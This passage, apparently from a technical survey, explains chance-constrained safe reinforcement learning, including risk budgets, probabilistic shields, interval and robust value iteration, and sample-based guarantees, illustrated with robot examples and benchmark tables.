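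The rule about the minimum matters whenever chance events can make the task riskier. Suppose the floor is wet in one run in ten, and on a wet floor even the safest route has a visit probability of 0.3. The wet runs use 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of the allowed 0.05, which leaves each dry run a budget of 0.02 / 0.9, or about 0.022. If the robot set a budget of 0.05 in both cases, the average would still be 0.05, but no policy could meet that budget on the wet floor. The true visit probability could reach 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075.

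### Learning within the budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build this bookkeeping into the environment in which a reinforcement-learning agent trains. They prove that every stationary policy in the enlarged model keeps the visit probability within the threshold, so the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards. Their method uses guaranteed upper bounds in place of the exact minimum visit probabilities. They also prove that the best reward in the enlarged model approaches the true optimum as those bounds tighten, provided some policy has a visit probability strictly below the threshold.

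The budget is a continuous number, so the enlarged model has infinitely many states and the linear program no longer applies directly. A neural network can take the budget as an input, but it has a fixed number of outputs, while the number of permitted choices varies with the budget. The researchers therefore give one output to each ordered pair of ordinary actions. If the budget allows the first action, the agent takes it. If the budget allows only the second, the agent chooses randomly between the two, giving the first the highest probability the budget allows. On the left of the fork with a budget of 0.05, the pair "risky, safe" means taking each action with probability 0.5.

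They tested the method in six environments:

| Environment | States | Threshold | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, version 1 | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Bridge crossing, version 2 | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pacman | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

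In the streaming task, the agent keeps a data buffer from emptying, and the protected states are those where it has used the fast download rate more than 20 times in 40 steps. In the bomb and bridge tasks, it crosses a grid with bombs or lava, and its moves sometimes take it somewhere unintended. In Pacman, it collects coins and avoids a ghost. The calculation of minimum visit probabilities for Pacman could ignore the coins because they don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent.

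The shielded agent used PPO, a standard learning algorithm that by itself does not account for the bound. The researchers compared it with plain PPO and with two methods that learn to satisfy a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian penalises visits and adjusts the penalty during training, while constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update to keep the estimated risk within the limit.

The shielded agent met the threshold throughout training in all six environments, and in the bomb and bridge tasks its expected reward came close to the maximum of 1. It learned a little more slowly than plain PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where an agent that ignores the lava can walk straight ahead. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither maximised reward in every task, and the shielded agent clearly outperformed both.

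The comparison is somewhat uneven because the shielded agent starts with the probabilities that matter for safety, while the other two agents have to learn about danger by encountering it. Still, it shows that when a designer knows these probabilities, building them into the environment works much better than leaving the agent to learn from experience.

### Shields for agents that someone else has trained

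An agent that divides its own budget has to train in the enlarged model. If a designer instead has a finished agent whose policy is too complicated to analyse, a shield can intercept each action the agent proposes and either pass it to the environment or replace it with a safer one.

The classical shield allows only actions that keep the visit probability at its minimum. When the threshold λ is 0 and some policy is certain to avoid the protected states, every policy is safe behind this shield, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe. When λ is positive, the shield still blocks every action that adds any risk, so the allowed risk goes unused.

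Earlier probabilistic shields tried to loosen this by comparing the minimum visit probability after the proposed action with the minimum in the current state, and blocking the action only if the ratio exceeds a set factor. Heck and colleagues show why this gives no overall guarantee. In their example, the agent must at some point take a step with a 0.1 chance of a visit, and before that it can take two optional risks of 0.1 each. Its visit probability is 0.1 if it takes neither, 0.19 if it takes one and 0.271 if it takes both. With λ = 0.2 it may take either one but not both. Each option raises the minimum from 0.1 to 0.19, so a shield that tolerates a doubling allows each of them, whatever the agent did before. With twenty such options in a row, the visit probability could reach 0.89. The factor can also be too strict, because where the minimum is 0, every multiple of it is also 0, so the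 shield allows no risk and blocks as much as the classical one.

Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can keep every policy within the threshold without interfering with some policy that is already within it. The fork with λ = 0.05 shows why.

An agent that would choose the risky action on both sides has a visit probability of 0.1, so a safe shield has to step in on at least one side. If it steps in on the left, it also blocks an agent that would take the risky action only on the left, because it receives the same history and the same proposal from both agents. The second agent has a visit probability of 0.05, which meets the bound. If the shield steps in on the right instead, it blocks the agent that would take the risky action only there.

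Whether the bound holds depends on what the agent would have done in branches that did not occur, but a shield observes only the current run. The proof no longer applies if the designer can read the agent's entire policy, because the designer can then compute its visit probability and accept or reject the whole policy.

### Guessing about the other branches

A shield that works from one run needs an assumption about the rest. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent plays as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk in the agent's choices,

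Σₖ Pr(hₖ) ( q(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ) ),

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the history up to step k, dₖ is the agent's choice there, and q(sₖ, dₖ) is the visit probability if the agent makes that choice and then plays as safely as it can. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays within λ − m(s₀). Their pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest play everywhere else. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the riskiest ones, and allows extra risk only when this total is large enough to bring the worst case within λ.

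Suppose the agent with two optional risks tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the first. The overall visit probability is then 0.145 under the safest continuation and 0.2305 under the riskiest. With λ = 0.2, the optimistic shield allows the coin toss and the pessimistic shield blocks it.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the bound, but it can let through one that doesn't. The pessimistic shield always enforces the bound, and it blocks a choice only while the choices so far are consistent with some policy that would break it. Between these lie the saturated shields. A saturated shield is safe, and allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. At the fork, an agent that always proposes the risky action would fare as follows:

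| Shield | Where it allows the risky action | Visit probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated, in favour of the right | right only | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Saturated, in favour of the left | left only | 0.05 | 5 |
| Optimistic | both sides | 0.10 | 7.5 |

Saturated shields always exist, and there are usually many of them. Heck and colleagues build towards one from a log of situations and the choices the agent proposed in them, but they give no algorithm that computes one directly. Their method starts with the classical shield and goes through the log, adding each choice to the allowed set only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the threshold.

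The result depends on the order of the log. If the first entry is the risky action on the right, the shield allows it and can never afterwards allow the risky action on the left, which is worth twice as much. The shield's construction ignores reward, which is its main disadvantage compared with the risk budget, where the agent divides the risk itself and learns to use it where it brings more reward. A designer who can retrain the agent has good reason to use the budget.

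A program can also extend the shield between the agent's runs, but not during one. If it updated the shield during a run, a robot that went left would get permission for the risky action there, because no action on the right had used up the allowance yet. A robot that went right would get permission for the same reason. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but the robot would take the risky action whichever way it went, so the visit probability would be 0.1.

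### How much the shields block

Heck and colleagues compared the designs on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management task and two drone-delivery grids. In each, some policy avoids the protected states with certainty. The table shows the results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the visit probability with the shield in place, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The additive shield is a variant of the factor-based one that limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio. The offline shield comes from a log, and the online shield grows between runs.

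| Task and threshold | No shield | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% |
| Small drone grid, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Large drone grid, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

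The additive shield often either behaved like the classical shield or had no effect. On the large drone grid, it gave the agent more freedom than the constructed shields did and led to fewer visits to protected states, but its design did not guarantee this. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive one.

A shield that ignores history takes less data to build, because a decision made once applies whenever the agent returns to the same state. In the power-management task with a threshold of 0.2, such a shield allowed every action a randomly acting agent proposed, while the offline shield blocked 16%. On the large drone grid with the reward-seeking agent, the shield that ignores history allowed no more actions than the classical shield.

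In most cases the offline shields nearly reached their final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. The online shield was the slowest, but it still handled about 700 decisions a second on the small drone grid, compared with about 2,700 for the classical shield. No shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

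## Keeping the bound when the model is approximate or unknown

The risk budgets and shields in the previous section depend on the model's transition probabilities. They can fail if the computer stops calculating too early, if the designer estimated the probabilities from limited data, or if the agent starts without a model.

### Stopping the calculation too early

Value iteration approaches visit probabilities from below, so stopping early understates the risk. Most tools stop when a round of updates changes no value by more than a small tolerance, often 10⁻⁶.

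Values can change very little in an update and still be far from their limits. Suppose a robot waits in a hallway. At each step it rolls into the records room with probability 10⁻⁷, docks permanently with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays where it is. Its visit probability is 0.5, because it is equally likely to end in either place. But the first update raises the hallway's value only from 0 to 10⁻⁷. That change is below the tolerance, so the program stops and reports a visit probability of 10⁻⁷.

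Widely used tools have made this error. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* gives a 41-state model whose correct answer is 0.5. The model checker MRMC returned 0, and PRISM returned about 0.194. A designer who allowed a probability of at most 0.2 would have accepted either result.

Interval iteration adds a second calculation that approaches the true value from above. Its values start at 0 in the states from which the agent is certain to avoid the protected set, and at 1 everywhere else. The program applies the same update to both sets of values. The update preserves order, so the true probability always lies between the two, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. For the minimum visit probability at the courier's junction, where the detour gives 0.6m + 0.1 and the shortcut gives 0.5, the bounds are:

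| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.2485 | 0.2525 |

After ten rounds, the designer knows that some policy can meet a threshold of 0.26 and that none can meet 0.24.

The bounds may never meet if the agent can go round a loop forever. In the building with the long and short routes, suppose there is no "stop" action. The robot can still go back and forth between the start and the corridor forever, so its minimum visit probability is 0. But the upper bound in both places falls only to 0.01, the risk of the long route, because each update can set one place's bound from the other's. A graph search fixes this by setting both upper bounds to 0 in advance. To compute the maximum visit probability, which shows how much risk a shield still allows, the program must instead merge each such loop into a single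 state that keeps the actions leading out of it.

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the bounds always meet after this preparation. The theorem guarantees a gap below 10⁻⁶ at the courier's junction after 132 rounds, though 27 are enough. Rounding could still push a bound past the true value, so the verified solver rounds every lower value down and every upper value up. On 49 benchmark problems with 1 million to 100 million states, it always converged and was about as fast as unverified solvers. The surrounding tool still uses unverified code to read the model and merge the loops.

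*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) finds an upper bound by guessing one and checking it. The method runs ordinary value iteration, adds a margin to the result to get a guess, and updates the guess once. If no value rises, the guess is a true upper bound. The values from ordinary iteration start below such a guess and stay below it after every update, so their limit cannot exceed it. In the paper's example, the true probability is 0.5, and value iteration with a tolerance of 0.05 stops at 0.42. The first guess, 0.47, rises to 0.476, so the method rejects it and continues value iteration with a smaller tolerance. At 0.474 it guesses 0.524, which falls to 0.519, proving that 0.524 is an upper bound.

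*Sound Value Iteration* derives an upper bound from the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. If v is the highest visit probability from any undecided state, then v is at most the probability of a visit within k steps, plus v times the probability that the run is still undecided. For the robot that always takes the detour, one step gives v ≤ 0.1 + 0.6v, so v ≤ 0.25, which is the exact answer.

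### Errors in the transition probabilities

Even an exact calculation can give the wrong visit probability if the model's probabilities are wrong. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance ε of the true one. We can then bound the error in a policy's visit probability one step at a time.

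Let wₖ be the visit probability when the first k steps follow the true probabilities and all later steps follow the model. Then w₀ is the figure the model gives, and wₖ tends to the true visit probability as k grows, as long as every run eventually ends. The values wₖ and wₖ₊₁ differ only in which probabilities govern one step. After that step, both follow the model, so each next state has the same visit probability in both cases, a number between 0 and 1. Averaging such numbers over two distributions within ε of each other gives results that differ by at most ε. The step matters only if the run is still undecided, so

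| wₖ₊₁ − wₖ | ≤ ε · Pr( the run is undecided after k steps ).

Summing over k turns the probabilities on the right into the expected number of steps before the run is decided:

| true visit probability − calculated visit probability | ≤ ε · E[ number of steps ].

This bound uses the expected number of steps in the real system. Swapping the two sets of probabilities gives the same bound but with the expected number of steps in the model, which the designer can compute.

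With ε = 0.001 and runs of 50 steps, the error can be as large as 0.05, so a policy with a calculated visit probability of 0.05 could have a true probability of 0.10. The actual error can come close to this bound. If every step has an extra 0.001 chance of entering the records room that the model omits, the visit probability over 50 steps rises from 0.05 to 0.096. To guarantee a true probability of at most 0.10, the designer would have to plan with a threshold of 0.05.

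Many model errors have a much smaller effect. If the visit probabilities of the possible next states differ by at most 0.1, an error of ε changes their average by at most 0.1ε. Over 50 steps this adds at most 5ε, or 0.005 when ε = 0.001. An error in where the robot stops within a safe hallway therefore matters little, but an error in the chance of entering the records room counts in full.

For missions without an end, the expected number of steps can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing. For example, a model may give a patrol robot no chance of entering the records room, but if the true chance is one in a million per step, the robot is certain to enter eventually.

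### Planning for the worst model

Instead of correcting the result afterwards, the planner can allow for errors in every update. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set C(s, a) of distributions that should contain the true one. The lowest visit probability that the agent can guarantee against every distribution in these sets satisfies

v(s) = minₐ max { Σₛ′ p(s′) v(s′) : p in C(s, a) }

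outside the protected set. If C gives a range for each transition probability, the maximum is easy to find. The planner gives every next state its lowest probability and then assigns the rest to the riskiest states first.

Suppose the courier's detour enters the records room with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, while the probability of returning to the junction stays at 0.6. In the worst case, the probability v of ever entering the room satisfies v = 0.6v + 0.15, which gives v = 0.375. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore no longer guaranteed, although the estimated value of v, 0.25, satisfied it.

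This method can be too cautious because it chooses the worst distribution separately in each state. Suppose a delivery drone passes two windows. A north wind gives it a 0.05 chance of drifting in at the first window and no chance at the second, and a south wind does the opposite. If the same wind blows all day, the visit probability is 0.05 in either case. But the method combines a north wind at the first window with a south wind at the second, which gives 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. With λ = 0.05, it rejects the route even though the route meets the limit under either wind.

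To avoid this, the designer can list complete models, one for each wind, and look for a policy that works in all of them. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) look for a single deterministic policy that reaches a required value in every model of a finite set. The agent can't see which model is the real one, so the policy must make the same choices in all of them.

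Their program combines a logic solver with a model checker. The solver fixes some of the policy's choices, and the model checker computes the best value that any completion of the policy could reach. If that value is too low, the solver discards every policy with those choices. When a complete policy passes, the solver looks for a model in which the policy fails. If one exists, the solver rules out the policy and continues searching. Otherwise, the policy is robust.

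With 30 minutes for each problem, the program solved 262 of 372 benchmarks, including 75 that no other tested tool solved. In one of them, a robot has to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid without knowing where they are, and one move in ten slips to the left. The program found a policy that uses the slips to spiral through every square, and its decision tree has only five nodes.

The required value can be a probability of at least 1 − λ of finishing safely. The program checks whether a permitted policy exists and returns one if so, but it does not look for the one with the highest reward.

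### From a grid to the real system

Planners often build a finite model of a continuous system by dividing it into cells. Omidi and colleagues did this for the ship on the river and estimated each transition from 100 simulated gusts. The linear program's guarantee then applies only to the finite model.

One source of error is that the model treats all positions in a cell alike, although a ship at the edge nearest the island is in more danger than one at the centre. Sampling can also miss rare events. A gust with probability 0.02 is missing from 100 samples about 13% of the time, and its probability in the model is then zero.

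For the guarantee to hold in the continuous system, the designer has to bound how much the transition probabilities vary within each cell, include the sampling error, and plan for the worst distribution in the resulting ranges. Smaller cells reduce this variation but increase the number of states. Simulating the finished policy in the continuous system is much easier, but it gives statistical evidence instead of a proof.

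### How many runs a low threshold needs

Suppose a designer tests a policy in n independent runs and sees no visit to a protected state. If the true visit probability per run is q, this happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on q is the value for which this probability is 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, the limit is close to 3/n for large n.

| Threshold | Runs without a visit needed for 95% confidence |
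|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million |

Even a policy that meets the threshold will often fail this test. If its true visit probability is half the threshold, it has only about a 22% chance of completing that many runs without a visit. Estimating the probability takes even more runs. If it is 0.01, the designer needs roughly 100 visits, and so about 10,000 runs, to estimate it to within about 10% of its value. If those runs take place in the real building, each visit is a harm that the bound was supposed to limit.

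A model can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a visit. If a visit requires three faults in a row, each with probability 0.1, its probability is 0.001. A thousand trials of each fault would estimate all three fault probabilities fairly well, even if no complete visit occurred. But the calculation is valid only if the model is right about how the faults combine, for example in assuming that one fault does not make the next more likely.

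### Bounds on the final policy

A learning method may guarantee that its final policy meets the bound, or that every policy it uses during training does. A guarantee on only the final policy can allow many visits during training. For example, if an agent's visit probability falls steadily from 0.3 to 0.02 over 1,000 training runs, the final policy meets a threshold of 0.05, but about 160 of the runs include a visit. These visits harm no one in a simulator, so a bound on the final policy may be enough there.

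Some methods use learning only because the model is too large to solve. The 2020 tree search of Brázdil and colleagues, for example, assumes known transition probabilities. Before each move, the algorithm builds a tree of possible futures, and a predictor trained on earlier runs estimates the reward and visit probability beyond the ends of the tree. A linear program over the tree then chooses action probabilities that keep the estimated visit probability within the allowance. The algorithm updates the allowance after each move.

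The experiments used mazes with gold and traps, and a gambler who must avoid losing everything. Each row below comes from 1,000 runs after training.

| Task | States | Threshold | Share of runs with a visit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 20 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 46.8 |
| Large maze | 6.5 million | 0 | 0 | 1,270 |
| Large maze | 6.5 million | 0.1 | 0.062 | 1,311 |
| Large maze | 6.5 million | 1 | 0.110 | 1,276 |
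| Gambler | 50 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 23.3 |
| Gambler | 200 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 97.3 |

In a maze with 1,136 states and a threshold of 0.1, an older tree search without a predictor failed in 65% of runs, while the new search failed in 0.1%. In another maze, with a threshold of 0, the robot could not safely step past a trap to reach the gold, so it circled until a random slip carried it past the trap.

Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantees, because the predictor may be wrong. In the large maze, the reward fell when the threshold rose from 0.1 to 1, which cannot happen with optimal policies. In the small maze, 94 visits in 1,000 runs are also consistent with a true visit probability of up to about 0.11, which is above the threshold. However, the largest model they found in earlier work that gave formal guarantees had only 752 states.

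Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give a guarantee for the final policy when the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. The learner also knows the rewards, the costs and a limit on how many next states each action can lead to.

The learner draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, uses them to estimate the transition distribution, and builds a set of distributions around each estimate that should contain the true one. It calculates each policy's risk using the worst distributions in these sets, but its reward using the estimates. If the sets contain the true distributions, the calculated risk is at least the true risk for every policy, so the learner can compare all policies using the same samples.

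With high probability, the returned policy meets a limit on the probability that its total discounted cost exceeds a budget. Because of the discounting, this bounds only the probability of early visits. For example, if the first entry into the records room costs 1, γ = 0.99 and the budget is 0.05, an entry exceeds the budget only if it happens within about the first 300 steps.

The number of samples per state and action grows in proportion to 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²), where ρ is a safety margin, and in proportion to a similar term for the accuracy of the reward. Halving ρ therefore quadruples the samples needed for safety. The learner's reward is compared only with that of policies whose risk is at least ρ below the limit. Lu and Yi prove that no method of this kind can do much better. They also assume that a solver can find the best permitted policy, though finding it may take a very long time.

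They tested the method on a model of an electricity network with a battery, requiring that the probability of the total overload exceeding its budget be at most 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the learner returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy in all 60. A method that instead limited the expected cost returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer.

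Lu and Yi also give a method that needs only complete simulated runs. It checks a candidate policy on fresh runs and reports the problem as unresolved if the policy might exceed the limit. With a single limit, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this check takes about 74,000 runs.

### Bounds during learning

A learning agent can guarantee a low visit probability from the first step only if it already knows something about its surroundings, because otherwise any action might lead straight into a protected state. The shielded agents in the previous section knew the probabilities that matter for safety, but less knowledge can be enough.

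*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) considers runs that end at a random time, when the agent reaches either a goal or a protected state. It assumes that the agent knows, for each state, an action that cannot lead directly into a protected state, and that no run lasts longer than a known number of steps T.

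This is enough for a safe starting policy. If the agent takes the safe action with probability at least 1 − λ/T at every step, each step adds at most λ/T to the visit probability, so the visit probability over the whole run is at most λ. The agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting the outcomes of its actions, and before each run it tries to solve the linear program with these estimates. If it finds a solution, it uses the resulting policy. Otherwise, it uses the starting policy.

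To allow for estimation errors, the safety row of the program adds 3ε̂ for each use of an action, where ε̂ bounds the total error in that action's estimated probabilities. One ε̂ covers the error in the chance of entering a protected state directly. The other two cover the error in where the agent goes next. The program may use any probabilities within the error bounds, and both these and the true probabilities can differ from the estimate by up to ε̂. The added terms accumulate along a run in the same way as the errors in the derivation above. With probability at least 1 − 2w, where the designer chooses w, every policy the agent uses has a visit probability of at most λ.

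Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on a model with five states, λ = 0.5 and w = 0.01. The visit probability stayed below the threshold in every run, and the reward approached the optimum of about 3.97.

A threshold of 0.5 is very loose, but a strict one slows learning. With λ = 0.05 and T = 50, the starting policy can take other actions at most once in 1,000 steps, so the agent learns little about them. The method could not start at the courier's junction, because both actions there can lead directly into the records room and nothing limits how often the detour returns the robot to the junction.

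*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) assumes no knowledge of the transition probabilities. The agent has a risk budget and learns a critic, a function that estimates the lowest future cost after each action. If the critic's estimates show that the agent's proposed action probabilities would exceed the budget, a shield shifts probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost.

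The guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is. If its largest error is Δ, the expected discounted cost stays within

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2. If the cost is 1 for the first visit and 0 otherwise, the expected cost can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is then empty. Keeping the excess to 0.01 would require an error of at most 0.00005. The agent doesn't know the critic's error, which is likely to be largest at the start of training. The method also bounds a discounted cost, so late visits count for little.

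The researchers ran the method with three random seeds on six simulated robot tasks, with cost limits of 5 or 10. It stayed within the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a short initial period on two tasks of circling inside a boundary. It did worse on the two tasks of driving to a goal past hazards. The researchers count it as unsafe on one, although its average cost was below the limit, and on the other its cost exceeded the limit once they included the spread between runs. Two competing methods earned somewhat more reward on the driving tasks but exceeded the limit. The theory covers finite models, whereas these tasks have continuous states, and it proves near-optimal reward only for deterministic environments. The results are encouraging evidence about average costs, but they do not guarantee a bound on visits to protected states.

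### Hidden states

So far, the agent has always known its current state. A robot with a poor camera may not know which room it is about to enter, or even whether it has already been in the records room, so the visited flag may be hidden too. The robot then has to plan with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update that belief after each observation.

Suppose the courier stands at a door that leads to the office with probability 0.9 and to the records room with probability 0.1. With λ = 0.05, it can go through the door with probability 0.5, so it makes the delivery with probability 0.45. Now suppose it has a camera that reads the sign on the door correctly 80% of the time. If the camera reads "office", the probability that the door leads to the records room falls to 0.027. If it reads "records", that probability rises to 0.31.

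If the robot goes in only after an "office" reading, its visit probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If it also goes in after 37.5% of the "records" readings, its visit probability rises to exactly the bound of 0.05, and it makes the delivery with probability 0.79.

Here the planner needed to consider only two beliefs after the reading, but in general there are infinitely many. Even if we round every probability to a multiple of 0.1, a model with 20 states has about 20 million beliefs, and the rounding adds another error to the visit probability. The linear program, which has one unknown for each state-action pair, is no longer an efficient exact method.

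Designers can limit the policy's memory instead of tracking exact beliefs, but the problem remains NP-hard. Heck and colleagues' program handles such policies, and it solved 88 of 106 benchmarks from a class of problems that includes finding them. It can also handle hidden states and an uncertain model together by requiring one policy to work in every model the designer lists.
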